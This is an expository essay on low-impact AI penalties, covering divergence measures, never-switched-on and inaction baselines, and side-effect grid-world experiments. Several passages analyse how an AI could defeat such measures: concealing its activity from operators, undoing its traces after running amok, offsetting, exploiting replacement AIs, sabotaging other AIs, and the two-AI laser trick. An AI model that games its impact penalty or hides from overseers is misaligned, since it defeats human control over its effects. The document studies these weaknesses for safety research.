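The largest cell difference does not have this property, and it can be tiny when a description has the millions of variables that Armstrong and Levinstein want. Suppose there are 100 independent yes-or-no variables, each fair in the baseline, and the AI raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.6 in all of them. The description has 2¹⁰⁰ cells, each with a baseline probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The cell that changes most is the one where every answer is "yes", and its new probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. The largest cell difference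 is therefore also about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, even though the AI has shifted every variable, whereas it would be 0.1 if the description contained only one of them.

Total variation for the same change is about 0.69, because the AI shifts the number of "yes" answers. The baseline gives about 50 and the AI about 60, so the probability of 56 or more rises from 0.14 with the AI off to 0.82 with it on. This event contains a vast number of cells, and the negligible changes in their individual probabilities add up to that large difference.

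The largest cell difference is still large when an AI forces the future into one cell. If the AI can make all 100 variables come out as it chooses, that cell's probability rises from almost nothing to almost 1. This is the sort of takeover that Armstrong and Levinstein worry about most. But the score is high only if the AI can control, or at least predict, nearly every variable. If it fixed 50 and left the other 50 to chance, the most probable cell would have a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, and the score would be about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. An AI could take over half the world, as described by these variables, without a noticeable penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum might also work, and the example suggests that a softer version would have to add up changes across cells.

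Adding them up also has a drawback when the list of variables is long. For 20 billion independent fair variables, a shift of one part in 100,000 in each gives a total variation of about 0.84. Real variables depend on one another, which reduces the effective number, but enough tiny predictable shifts still bring total variation close to its maximum of 1, and a catastrophe can then add almost nothing to it. Kullback–Leibler divergence has no maximum. As Gibbs and Su note, it adds up over independent variables, so the 100 variables shifted to 0.6 contribute 0.020 nats each and 2.01 in total. A thousand such variables would contribute 20.1 nats, while total variation would rise only from 0.69 to just under 1.

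The AI also has to estimate these quantities, probably from a limited number of simulated futures. Suppose it draws 1,000 futures with itself on and 1,000 with itself off, and describes each with 100 fair binary variables that it does not affect. The two distributions are identical, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, so two draws almost never match. A direct count would give a total variation of 1 instead of the true value of 0. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur et al., 2009) shows that the direct estimate of total variation does not reliably approach the true value even as the samples grow, and reports that a standard estimator of Kullback–Leibler divergence can converge arbitrarily slowly. Distances that take account of how similar two outcomes are do better, because they treat outcomes that nearly match as partly agreeing.

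### Distances that depend on how different the outcomes are

None of the measures so far accounts for how different two outcomes are. Suppose a vase stands at one end of a metre-long shelf. One robot always nudges it by 1 centimetre, and another always pushes it to the far end. If the description distinguishes these positions, total variation is 1 and Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite for both robots, compared with leaving the vase alone.

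Earth mover's distance, or Wasserstein distance, treats each probability distribution as a pile of earth. The designer first sets a distance between every pair of outcomes. The measure is the least total work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The nudge gives a distance of 1 × 1 = 1, and the push gives 1 × 100 = 100. A robot that moves the vase 10 centimetres half the time gives 0.5 × 10 = 5. SafeLife, a set of environments for testing AI side effects, uses a form of this distance to measure them.

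For the robot with the box, the designer has to decide how a broken vase compares with a moved box. Let a change in delivery count as a distance of 1 and a change in the vase as a distance of w. The earth mover's distance is then 0.949 + 0.01w for the careful plan and 0.959 + 0.39w for the hasty one. If w is 1, the scores are 0.96 and 1.35. If w is 10, they are 1.05 and 4.86. The designer can separate the plans as widely as they want by raising w, but that requires stating how much the vase matters, which is the kind of judgment an impact measure was supposed to avoid. If every pair of different outcomes is a distance of 1 apart, the earth mover's distance equals total variation, as *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) notes.

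Earth mover's distance also treats a small chance of a huge change as equivalent to a small change that is certain. In an example from Gibbs and Su, a point stays at 0 with probability 1 − 1/n and jumps to n with probability 1/n. Its earth mover's distance from a point that always stays at 0 is (1/n) × n = 1, however large n is, while the total variation distance is 1/n, which shrinks as n grows. For an AI with a one-in-a-million chance of changing the world beyond recognition, total variation is negligible, but earth mover's distance is large if the designer has assigned a large enough distance to the ruined world.

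Total variation and earth mover's distance are both examples of what Sriperumbudur and colleagues call integral probability metrics. These start from a family of functions f that each assign a number to every outcome, and take the largest change in expected value that any of them shows:

max over f of |E_p[f] − E_q[f]|

If the family contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the result is total variation. If it contains every function whose values at any two outcomes differ by no more than the distance between those outcomes, the result is earth mover's distance.

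Armstrong and Levinstein arrive at a similar measure by way of what people might value. They take a large set of utility functions, each a way of scoring worlds, and want it to make little difference to any of them whether the AI is on. One way to get the set is to have the AI, or another very capable system, choose a class that probably includes the utility functions humans have or could have. Designers would then add others as a safeguard and remove any that care directly about X. The formula is

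R = max |E(u′ | S and X) − E(u′ | S and not-X)|

where the maximum runs over every utility function u′ in the set and every collection S of facts, drawn from a long list, that could be true with the AI on or off.

Without the extra facts, the set could contain just two functions for the robot, one worth 1 if the box arrives and one worth 1 if the vase is intact. The careful plan changes their expected values by 0.949 and 0.01, and the hasty plan by 0.959 and 0.39. The maximum for each plan again comes from the delivery, so it doesn't reflect the effect on the vase. Adding a function that values the vase at 10 raises the hasty plan's score to 3.9 and leaves the careful plan's at 0.949. The scale of each function therefore matters as much as its content, and a function with a large enough range would determine the penalty by itself.

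The extra facts let the measure detect effects that cancel on average. An AI might plan to help Alice win the election if a coin lands heads and Bob if it lands tails. Alice's overall chance of winning would not change, but her chance given the result of the toss would change a great deal. But the extra facts can also undo the earlier remedy for chaos. If they include that the vote is tied and that the last voter's choice depends on his breakfast, then the apricots determine the winner given those facts, and the harmless breakfast gets the maximum penalty. Naiff and Goel restate the measure for an AI choosing between an action and doing nothing, but they keep the maximum over facts, so their version has the same problem.

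### How much evidence the AI leaves behind

Since an ideal forecaster with complete data from 50 years ahead might always find some trace of the AI, Armstrong and Levinstein also propose counting how much data the forecaster needs. Let g^ρ be a random sample containing a fraction ρ of all the information in a slice of the world at that date, and let b be what was known before the AI's switch-on. R is the smallest ρ at which the AI expects the ratio

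P(g^ρ | X, b) / P(g^ρ | not-X, b)

or its inverse to exceed 10. They call the threshold of 10 somewhat arbitrary. For a forecaster who starts at even odds, a ratio of 10 means odds of ten to one that the AI was on.

The 100 yes-or-no variables can serve as the data in the slice. If the AI shifts each variable's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, each variable in the sample multiplies the expected ratio in futures with the AI on by 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04. The expected ratio passes 10 after 59 of the 100 variables, so R is 0.59. If the AI shifts each probability to 0.9 instead, the factor is 1.64 and the expected ratio passes 10 after five variables, so R is 0.05.

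A larger disturbance gives a smaller R, because an AI that greatly changes the world leaves traces everywhere. Putting the printed formula for R into U = u − μR would therefore reward the AI for being easy to detect, so a designer has to invert it, for example by penalising 1 − R. The formula also needs a rule for an AI so unobtrusive that the ratio never reaches 10. If each of the 100 variables moves only to 0.51, the expected ratio for the whole set is 1.04, and no value of ρ satisfies the condition. Setting R to 1 in such cases would make the inverted penalty zero.

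Armstrong's 2013 post *Reduced impact AI* had used the expected ratio itself as the penalty, with the whole slice as data. This version does rise with impact. If the AI takes the expectation over futures in which it is on, the expected ratio equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between the two versions of the slice, so it is also very sensitive to anything that would be rare without the AI. A commenter objected that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. The reply was that the AI would have to deceive an intelligence greater than its own. It would need to recreate the art and engineering of the lost decades, produce people with false memories, and overtake light that had already left the solar system.

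The idea of sampling the slice came from discussions between Armstrong and Yudkowsky. *Reduced impact in practice* (Armstrong, 2014) describes two computers in similar shielded rooms, one running an AI that wants to make paperclips and the other running a simple program that calculates digits of the number e until somebody deletes it. The AI has low impact if a superintelligence sampling the future would need as much data to reach a ratio of 90 to 1 on whether the AI ran as on whether the program ran. This replaces an absolute standard with a comparison to something known to be harmless. Armstrong noted that the AI could defeat the test by finding out whether the program had run and writing the answer all over the universe, along with its paperclips, which would make both computers equally easy to detect. He suggested counting only evidence about the program that is not also evidence about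 the AI, but did not work out the details.

### A penalty at every step

Engineers who design controllers had a penalty of this form before the AI safety proposals. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, starts from a system that changes state at random when nobody controls it. In his model a controller can choose new probabilities for the next state directly, and pays for the change. Write q(x′|x) for the uncontrolled probability of moving from state x to state x′, p(x′|x) for the controlled one, and c(x) for the cost of being in state x. The total cost of one step is

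c(x) + KL(p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x))

The second term is zero only if the controller changes nothing. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that without this term, a controller free to choose the probabilities would send the system to the lowest-cost state with certainty.

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009), also by Todorov, illustrates the trade-off with a coin. Heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the uncontrolled coin is fair. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of 0.5. Forcing tails removes that cost but has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69. The best choice is to reduce the probability of heads to 0.27, for a total of 0.38. In general, the best controlled probabilities are the uncontrolled ones multiplied by a factor that falls exponentially with the future cost of each state:

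p(x′|x) ∝ q(x′|x) · exp(−v(x′))

Here v(x′) is the lowest expected total cost from x′ onwards. This formula turns a hard optimisation problem into a set of linear equations, which is much of the method's appeal. It also gives zero probability to any transition that has zero probability in the uncontrolled system, so the controller can't cause a transition that would never happen without it.

If the robot can choose any distribution over the four outcomes, the formula becomes p(i) ∝ q(i) · exp(u(i)/μ). Outcomes B and C both include a delivery, so the formula multiplies both by the same factor, and their ratio stays at the baseline's 20 to 1. With μ at about 0.14, the robot delivers the box with probability 0.97, as under the careful plan, but it breaks the vase in one delivery out of 21, compared with one out of 97 under the careful plan. The robot keeps the baseline's rate of accidents per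 delivery because the penalty treats being more careful than the baseline as a further departure from it.

A penalty at each step also covers changes that don't show in the final state. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* shows that minimising the step-by-step costs is equivalent to minimising the task cost plus one Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of whole paths. A path contains its final state, so by the data-processing inequality this divergence is at least as large as the one between final states. The robot is therefore penalised both for smashing the vase at noon and for replacing it by evening.

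The penalty also appears in models of human decisions. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* takes the reward at each step and subtracts λ times the divergence from a default policy, which has the same form as u − μR.

Todorov's model assumes much more control than a real AI has. *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost* (Bušić and Meyn, 2018) points out that the uncontrolled probabilities often include disturbances from nature, such as wind acting on a moving vehicle. The standard solution adjusts those probabilities too, as if the driver could choose the wind. The paper's method restricts the controller to what its actions can influence, but requires more computation than the original linear equations.

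## Comparing with a world where the AI was never switched on

The baseline column in the robot's table describes a day when the robot is off. A running AI has to work out such a column for itself, using the definition of conditional probability:

P(A | not-X) = P(A and not-X) / P(not-X)

If the AI is certain to be on, P(not-X) is zero and the fraction is undefined. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore build a small chance of failure into the switch. The start signal travels along a wire that passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, and the noise very occasionally stops the signal. X then means that the signal gets through, and not-X means that it is stopped.

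The chance of failure can be as small as the designers like. Suppose the gas stops the robot's signal once in a million starts, and the vase breaks in 1% of those cases. Then P(vase broken and not-X) is 10⁻⁸, P(not-X) is 10⁻⁶, and their ratio is 0.01. If the gas stopped one signal in ten, both numbers would be 100,000 times larger and the ratio would still be 0.01. Designers can therefore keep P(X) very close to 1, so that the AI almost always runs, without changing the baseline. No failure has to happen either, because the AI forecasts what would follow one, as it would for any other physical event.

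The AI has to find the right wire in its own model of the world. Armstrong considered this much simpler than what other definitions of a counterfactual require. Naiff and Goel group this baseline with one in which the AI is on but has never acted, and point out that both require reasoning about a past that didn't happen.

### Conditioning and intervening

Conditioning on not-X means looking at the cases where the AI is off, including whatever tends to accompany them. Intervening means setting the switch to "off" and leaving everything that came before it unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of A under this intervention as P(A | do(not-X)).

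The two can differ widely. Suppose the robot's owner leaves it off only on days when there is a children's party in the room, which is one day in ten. The children break the vase at 30% of parties. On other days, the vase has a 0.01 probability of breaking without the robot. Conditioning on "off" selects the party days, so the baseline probability of a broken vase is 0.30. The careful plan's 0.02 differs from that by 0.28 and the hasty plan's 0.40 by only 0.10, so the penalty would favour the hasty plan.

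Intervening on the switch doesn't change the probability of a party day, so the baseline is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039. If the robot adds the same independent risk on party days as on other days, setting the switch to "on" gives about 0.049 for the careful plan and 0.418 for the hasty one. The differences from the baseline are now 0.01 and 0.38, which correctly ranks the careful plan as having less impact.

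A switch that depends only on chance removes the disagreement, because no earlier event is connected with whether the gas stops the signal. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditioning for simplicity, but note that another kind of supposition may be better for finding the causal consequences of X rather than what X is evidence for.

Very rare failures can bring the problem back. Suppose the gas stops one signal in a million, but a power cut stops one in 10,000. If not-X means "the signal didn't arrive", power cuts account for 99% of its probability, and the AI would be comparing its own effects with a blackout. The designers can define not-X more narrowly, as the gas stopping the signal. Even then, if the AI is unsure how the gas behaves, a stopped signal is evidence for theories in which the gas stops signals more often, so the forecasts for X and not-X would be based on slightly different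 physics.

Intervening also has faults. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow* gives the example of a murder trial where a journalist blurts out that the defendant took part in a gang brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if the defendant hadn't. A juror who sets the brawl to "false" but keeps everything she has seen must explain why the journalist and the judge spoke as they did. The best explanation may be a conspiracy to frame the defendant, which would make him innocent. Conditioning leads to the same explanation, and it also has to account for earlier facts such as the defendant's gang tattoo. The result of an intervention also depends on the direction of the causal arrows, and the same facts can often fit more than one causal diagram.

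An AI that assumed not-X while remembering that it was running would be in the juror's position. Daniel Dewey raised a version of this problem with Armstrong. A forecaster who knows that the signal failed, but sees the AI produce a coherent message, will conclude that something else started the AI, perhaps a cosmic ray. In *Reduced impact AI*, the forecasts for X and not-X therefore share only B, the background knowledge from before the start. Armstrong also bans the AI from reasoning from its own existence, since otherwise it could dismiss not-X as impossible. One commenter imagined an AI that restarted itself from a point on the wire beyond the gas, then decided that it was a different AI and that the penalty did not apply to it. Armstrong replied that this looked like the reasoning he had banned, but gave no method for enforcing the ban.

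### Hiding whether the AI is running

Even an AI that does nothing harmful changes the world if people know it is on. If the press films the start, the futures under X and not-X differ from the first minute, whatever the AI then decides. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend putting the AI in a sealed box so that people cannot see that it is active. Any visible effect then comes from the AI's decisions and not from its existence. Safety researchers usually propose boxes for another reason, to stop an AI from acting.

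Armstrong had described such a room in *Reduced impact AI*. The AI can move around and has tools that would let it leave. After an hour, the operators overwrite its mind and shake the room vigorously. The privacy lets the AI behave as though it had never been switched on. In one example, paperclips constantly flow in and out of the room and nobody counts them carefully, so the AI can add a few without leaving a detectable trace.

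A commenter asked what this offered over ordinary boxing. Armstrong agreed that his design did not yet differ much from a really well-boxed AI, but called his box epistemic. Another commenter added that a more capable AI is harder to confine but better at keeping its own impact low, if that is its goal. That advantage assumes the AI's goal is correctly specified, while an ordinary box is supposed to help when it isn't.

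The box stops working once the AI does something useful that people notice. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that people might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI acted, and that this might affect AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. The AI can predict much of this, so it counts as impact. Suppose the description of the world includes whether newspapers report a successful run, with probability 0.95 under X and 0 under not-X. Under total variation, every plan that succeeds publicly then scores between 0.95 and 1, so the scores of a harmless plan and a catastrophic one can differ by at most 0.05. Exempting the AI's output from the penalty removes some of this effect but has its own risks.

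Penalizing an AI when people learn about it also gives it a reason to hide its activity from everyone, including the operators who are supposed to check what it did.

*The mathematics of reduced impact* suggests that the problem is serious only for the first few runs. Once such systems are common, one more makes little social difference, so committing to run a million different experiments might reduce the effect of each. But this works because the news would exist even if one particular AI had failed to start. The measure also excludes anything else that other AIs would have done anyway, including harm.

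### After a failed start

The baseline also depends on what people do when the AI fails to start. *Humans get different counterfactuals* identifies two risks. The operators may conclude from such an improbable event that all their models are wrong, and act wildly. Or they may be embarrassed and turn the AI on again. The AI would then be compared with a world in turmoil, or with one where the same AI started a few minutes later.

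The post proposes a second obstacle on the wire, ahead of the gas, that stops the signal 1% of the time. The operators can't tell which of the two stopped it, but the AI can, and it still uses the gas for its baseline. If the gas stops the signal with a tiny probability ε, then

P(first obstacle | start failed) ≈ 1 − 100ε

If ε is one in a million, this is 0.9999. The operators will therefore treat a failure caused by the gas as an ordinary one-in-a-hundred event and have no reason to doubt their models. A 1% chance is also large enough to plan for, so they can take out insurance or commit in advance not to try again immediately.

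The extra obstacle removes the shock, but the operators would still want to retry. Preventing a retry depends on their commitment, which must be credible to an AI that is good at predicting people. They really would have to leave an expensive system idle in one project out of a hundred. A promise to wait three months may not be enough. An AI that expects a replacement after three months could arrange for its effects to appear in the fourth month, and if the replacement would do the same, the two futures would match at every date. The post adds that the method is unsuitable if not-X is very dangerous.

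### How replacements dilute the measure

The effect of a retry is easy to calculate. Let p be the distribution of futures with the AI on, and q the distribution with no such AI at all. Suppose that after a failed start the operators switch on a replacement with probability r, and that it has the same effects as the original. The baseline is then a mixture:

P(· | not-X) = r·p + (1 − r)·q

Subtracting this from p leaves (1 − r)(p − q), so the measured total variation is

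TV(p, P(· | not-X)) = (1 − r) · TV(p, q)

With r = 0.9, an AI that really changes the distribution by 0.5 gets a score of 0.05. The score falls to 0.005 with r = 0.99 and to zero with r = 1, however destructive the AI is. A laboratory that has spent years building an AI would probably try again, so values of r near 1 are realistic.

If r were known and fixed, the designers could make up for the dilution by multiplying the penalty weight by 1/(1 − r). But that factor is 10 for r = 0.9 and 100 for r = 0.99, and few people could estimate their own persistence so precisely.

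Other divergences do worse. The mixture gives every outcome at least r times its probability under p, so the ratio of p to the mixture never exceeds 1/r. Kullback–Leibler divergence is then at most ln(1/r), or 0.105 nats for r = 0.9, and chi-squared is at most 1/r − 1, or 0.11. If in each case the replacement follows the same plan, chi-squared on the robot's full table falls from 45 to 0.09 for the careful plan and from 169 to 0.10 for the hasty one, which almost eliminates the wide gap that made chi-squared attractive.

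The overview page *Low impact* describes the same weakness in a case without a failed start, and credits Armstrong with noticing it first. Two AIs share a task, and either will take over all of it if the other stops. Each calculates that the work would get done almost identically without it, so each counts its own impact as close to zero, although together they change a great deal. An AI might also build its own backup. *Low impact* measures impact against an AI that is on but takes no action, and under that baseline a backup built during one task hides the AI's effects in the next. The never-switched-on baseline handles this case better, because an AI that never started could not have built the backup, so the backup's effects count in full. This advantage disappears if the operators restart the AI through the wire for every new task, since the backup then already exists when the comparison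 begins.

A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* asked what would happen if somebody needed a second AI within the 50 years before the comparison. Armstrong answered that a second AI that runs regardless of the first is not a problem, since it is present under both X and not-X. The comparison therefore doesn't attribute the second AI's effects to the first. But if the second AI would have caused the same harm as the first, the comparison also misses the first AI's contribution to that harm.

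### Destructive AIs that count as low impact

So far the replacement has copied the original. If its behaviour is instead fixed and destructive, moving the distribution of futures by 0.5, then with r = 0.9 the baseline already includes 90% of that shift. An AI that left the world alone would differ from the baseline by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while one that caused the same destruction as the replacement would differ by 0.05. Whenever r is above one half, an AI gets a lower penalty for causing that destruction than for leaving the world alone.

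If all the AIs use the same measure, this pattern can sustain itself. Each AI is destructive because the next one would be, and each counts as low impact. A harmless pattern sustains itself in the same way, since destruction incurs a high penalty when the next AI would be harmless. The penalty alone doesn't determine which pattern the AIs settle into.

The operators could promise to fall back on a different safe AI design if the low-impact AI fails to start. If that design works, they may not need the low-impact one. If it ruins the world, the baseline is a ruined world. But the fallback could also be safe and less useful than the low-impact AI, as when the robot's owner hires a porter to carry the box after a failed start.

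### Making the AI ignore the others

Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that people would probably just turn the AI on again, and suggest adapting a method from *Acausal trade barriers* to make the AI leave later attempts out of account. That post concerns two AIs with no contact. Clippy values paperclips and Stapley values staples. Each can make ten of the items the other values, or one of its own. Because they reason identically, both expect the other to make the same choice, so both cooperate and each gets ten. To break up the arrangement, the post replaces Clippy's utility p with

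p′ = p − E(p | not-X)

where X is now the event that Clippy starts. If both cooperate, Stapley would make ten paperclips even if Clippy had never started, so p′ is about 0. If both make their own items, Clippy's single paperclip exists only because Clippy does, and p′ is 1. With the same change to Stapley's utility, both stop cooperating. An AI with such a utility gets credit only for what would not have happened without it.

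Armstrong and Levinstein don't spell out the adaptation, but a direct version cancels the dilution in simple cases. Suppose a drastic plan gains 0.3 in task reward over an untouched world and has a true total variation of 0.5. With μ = 1, the AI should reject the plan, because it scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. With r = 0.9, the penalty is diluted to 0.05, so the plan scores 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 and the AI accepts it. If the designers also subtract the reward expected under not-X, the gain shrinks by the same factor as the penalty, and the AI rejects the plan at 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02. This holds only if the AI treats its own choice and its replacement's as one choice, as Clippy and Stapley do. If it takes the replacement's behaviour as given, the subtracted reward is a constant and doesn't affect its decision.

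Readers of the post disagreed about how many problems the event X solves. One worried that an AI rewarded for its own contribution would replace every other paperclip maker with its own subagents. The reply was that X refers to the AI's creation, not its continued existence. The other makers would have produced their paperclips under not-X, so taking over their work earns the AI no reward. Another reader objected that the definition still has to specify which AI the event starts. The author thought defining an event was much easier than defining an identity.

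A different repair changes what the AI acts on. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, and propose making each one indifferent to whether the others exist. They refer to Armstrong's post *Utility vs Probability*, which shows how to make an AI behave as if it held a different belief without deceiving it. Let Y be the event that another AI is running. The advantage of action a over action b is

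P(Y)·[u(a|Y) − u(b|Y)] + P(not-Y)·[u(a|not-Y) − u(b|not-Y)]

Doubling every utility in the worlds where Y holds has the same effect on the AI's choices as doubling the odds of Y. Multiplying those utilities by zero makes the AI act as if Y never happens, while its beliefs stay accurate. Giving the AI false beliefs instead would be riskier, because they might not last.

The method assumes that the AI can't affect Y. If it can, and it assigns zero value to every world with a second AI, it may gain by sabotaging that AI. The designers can add a constant that makes the two cases equally attractive on average, but the right constant depends on the AI's probability estimates, and the cases can stop being equally attractive as events unfold. In the post's example, an AI is indifferent about a coin toss until somebody it dislikes bets on the result.

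An impact penalty compares forecasts and doesn't add up utilities over outcomes, so for R the simplest equivalent is to calculate both distributions assuming that no replacement starts. This restores q as the baseline. The assumption has to be imposed as an intervention, because conditioning on it would select the unusual worlds in which a laboratory gives up after one failed start, perhaps because it has burned down or run out of money.

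Indifference also has a drawback: AIs that each count as low impact can together have a huge impact. *High impact from low impact* uses this deliberately. In its example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser needs two coordinates to hit it. Deflecting the asteroid would be a huge impact, so a single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser. The designers instead ask one AI for the first coordinate and another for the second, and have each act as if the other's answer will be scrambled. Each expects the laser to miss, so each can give a correct coordinate at almost no penalty, and the laser deflects the asteroid. The penalty is supposed to prevent this kind of effect, which is welcome here only because the designers chose the task.

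A commenter pointed out that an AI that acts as though the asteroid will hit could run a Ponzi scheme to pay for more computers. It could take money only from people who wouldn't want it back before the impact, and count this as harmless. *High impact from low impact continued* describes a more general flaw. The first AI could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if the second AI is off and does something else entirely if it is on. Since the first AI acts as if the second is off, it isn't penalized for what the robot does when the second is on, even though the second actually is on.

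The post tentatively suggests penalising the first AI if a superintelligence, seeing only that AI's output, could tell that it mattered to the first AI whether the second was on. A robot whose program takes no account of the second AI would behave the same whether or not that AI was on, and would probably be safe in both cases. Armstrong and Levinstein add that this fails if the AIs can move around and see each other. Each would then have to act as if the other were off while watching it work, and its behaviour would become undefined.

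## Comparing with the starting state or with doing nothing

The never-switched-on baseline requires a noisy wire, a sealed room and a promise not to try again after a failed start. Researchers who train agents in simulated environments usually use a simpler baseline. They start the environment in a known state, give the agent one action that does nothing, and work out what would have happened if the agent had taken it. There are no operators to react to a failed start, so the problem of replacements doesn't arise. But the designer still has to decide when the inaction begins, and this affects which behaviour the penalty encourages.

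### Three baselines as distributions

Let s₀ be the state in which the agent starts. Write P₀(s′ | s) for the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step if the agent does nothing, and P₀ᵏ(s′ | s) for the same probability over k steps. These are the transition probabilities under the inaction policy, which always takes the "do nothing" action. At time t, the baseline distribution q can take three forms:

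- Starting state: q(s) = 1 if s = s₀, and 0 otherwise
- Inaction since the start: q(s) = P₀ᵗ(s | s₀)
- Inaction for the last step: q(s) = P₀(s | sₜ₋₁)

In the third formula, sₜ₋₁ is the state the agent actually reached, whatever it did to get there. Lindner and colleagues write both inaction baselines as distributions this way. The last-step version comes from Alexander Turner's work on attainable utility preservation, and most papers call it the stepwise inaction baseline.

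If only the agent can change the environment, doing nothing leaves it in its starting state, so the first two baselines are identical. They differ once people, other machines or the weather also change the environment.

### The starting state and interference

In the robot's table, the day begins with the box undelivered and the vase intact, so the starting-state baseline gives outcome A a probability of 1. If the robot stands still all day, A has a probability of only 0.97, because somebody else may deliver the box and an accident may break the vase. The robot's total variation from the baseline is therefore 0.03. Blocking the corridor so that nobody else can deliver the box lowers this to 0.01, and also guarding the vase against accidents lowers it to zero. Interference means staying near the baseline by stopping changes that the AI did not cause.

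*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* uses a small grid world that represents a sushi restaurant to test for interference. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt, so the task gives it no reason to touch the food. The starting-state baseline gives it a reason to push the dish off before the person eats it, because an eaten dish is an irreversible change from the start.

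The researchers trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes with each penalty, tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300, and kept the weight that worked best. They scaled scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant taking the sushi. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both lowered its score to 0. With either inaction baseline, the same penalties raised its score to nearly 1.

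One starting-state penalty avoided interference only because it was always at its maximum. It measured whether the agent could still return to the exact starting state, which was impossible whatever the agent did. A comparison of probabilities fails in the same way if the description records the dish's position on the moving belt, because every plan, including doing nothing, then has a total variation distance of 1 from the starting state.

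The starting-state baseline also counts improvements made by other people as deviations. In a grid world described by Marklund and colleagues, the state moves one square towards the square people most want with probability 0.8 at each step, as long as nobody deploys an agent. The expected value of that future is about 7.8. Staying in the starting state forever would be worth about 4.1, and the other 3.7 comes from people's continued work. An AI that held this world at its starting state would have a perfect impact score but would destroy almost half of the value.

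### Inaction since the start and offsetting

An agent with the inaction baseline leaves the sushi alone, because the person also eats it in the world where the agent does nothing. The same paper shows a flaw in this baseline with a second conveyor belt, which carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward for taking the vase off, and should then stay still. But the vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. The agent can collect the reward and then undo its own effect by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, which is called offsetting.

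Suppose that an episode has 20 steps and that the vase would break at step 5 if left alone. If a robot takes it off the belt and puts it straight back, it breaks at step 8 instead. The robot gets a reward of 1 for taking the vase off, and its penalty at each step is μ times the total variation distance from doing nothing, measured on whether the vase is intact. Keeping the vase safe brings a total penalty of 16μ, for steps 5 to 20, while putting it back brings only 3μ. With μ = 0.05, keeping the vase safe yields 0.20 and putting it back yields 0.85. Lowering μ narrows the gap, but putting the vase back scores higher than keeping it safe for any positive μ. Above μ = ⅓, the robot does best by leaving the vase on the belt from the start.

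In the experiments, the penalties that counted reversible changes nearly always led to offsetting with this baseline, while an agent without any penalty scored 0.98. Some penalties that counted only irreversible losses didn't lead to offsetting, because an agent can put a vase back on the belt after taking it off, so there was nothing to offset. A measure that compares the probabilities of states also counts reversible changes, so it can't avoid offsetting in this way.

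Under both baselines, the robot that delivers a box has an incentive to carry it back once it has its reward, because doing so reduces the deviation. The starting-state baseline did well on the vase belt only because the vase happened to be intact at the start.

Naiff and Goel add that undoing an old change can be more harmful than leaving it, because people may have since made decisions that rely on it. The inaction baseline doesn't account for that harm, because it measures impact only against the world that would have existed without the agent.

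In a random environment, an inaction baseline can also reward interference if the agent updates only one side of the comparison with what it observes. The formula for q is a forecast from the start, and the agent's own distribution p should be one too. The agents in these experiments instead compare their current state with the baseline state. This makes no difference in a grid world without chance events, but it does in the robot's room. Suppose the robot stands idle and a colleague delivers the box, which had a probability of 0.02. The observed outcome B now has probability 1, and its total variation from the baseline column is 0.98. If the robot carries the box back to where it was, the total variation drops to 0.03. Calculating a single penalty at the start, for the agent's whole plan against a whole day of inaction, avoids this problem but requires a forecast of everything the agent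 will do.

In Yudkowsky's hurricane example, the AI has a reason to destroy Florida if the penalty compares what it knows after answering with a world where it never answered. If the comparison starts from the present moment, Florida's escape from the hurricane is already part of the default, so the AI has no effect to cancel.

### Inaction for the last step and delayed effects

The last-step baseline restarts the comparison from the present at every step. Taking the vase off the belt incurs one penalty, in the same step as the reward. After that, the baseline includes the safe vase, so putting it back on the belt would incur a second penalty. In the experiments, the agent left the vase off the belt under every penalty that used this baseline.

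The simplest form of the baseline misses anything that takes time. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would also have led to a broken vase, so the agent incurs no penalty then either. The remedy is to compare rollouts, simulated continuations from a given state. One begins with the agent's action and the other with doing nothing, and both then follow the inaction policy:

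- pₖ = the distribution k steps later, if the agent takes its action now and nothing after that
- qₖ = the distribution at the same moment, if the agent does nothing now or later

*Penalizing side effects* adds up the differences at all future steps, with less weight on later ones. With total variation as the distance, its method gives

R = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ · TV(pₖ, qₖ)

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the vase is certain to break three steps after the agent lets go, and otherwise certain to survive, then R = γ³, which is 0.97 for γ = 0.99. If it falls for 100 steps, R is only 0.37. Turner's original version compared the two rollouts at one chosen future step, which takes less computation but ignores everything that happens afterwards.

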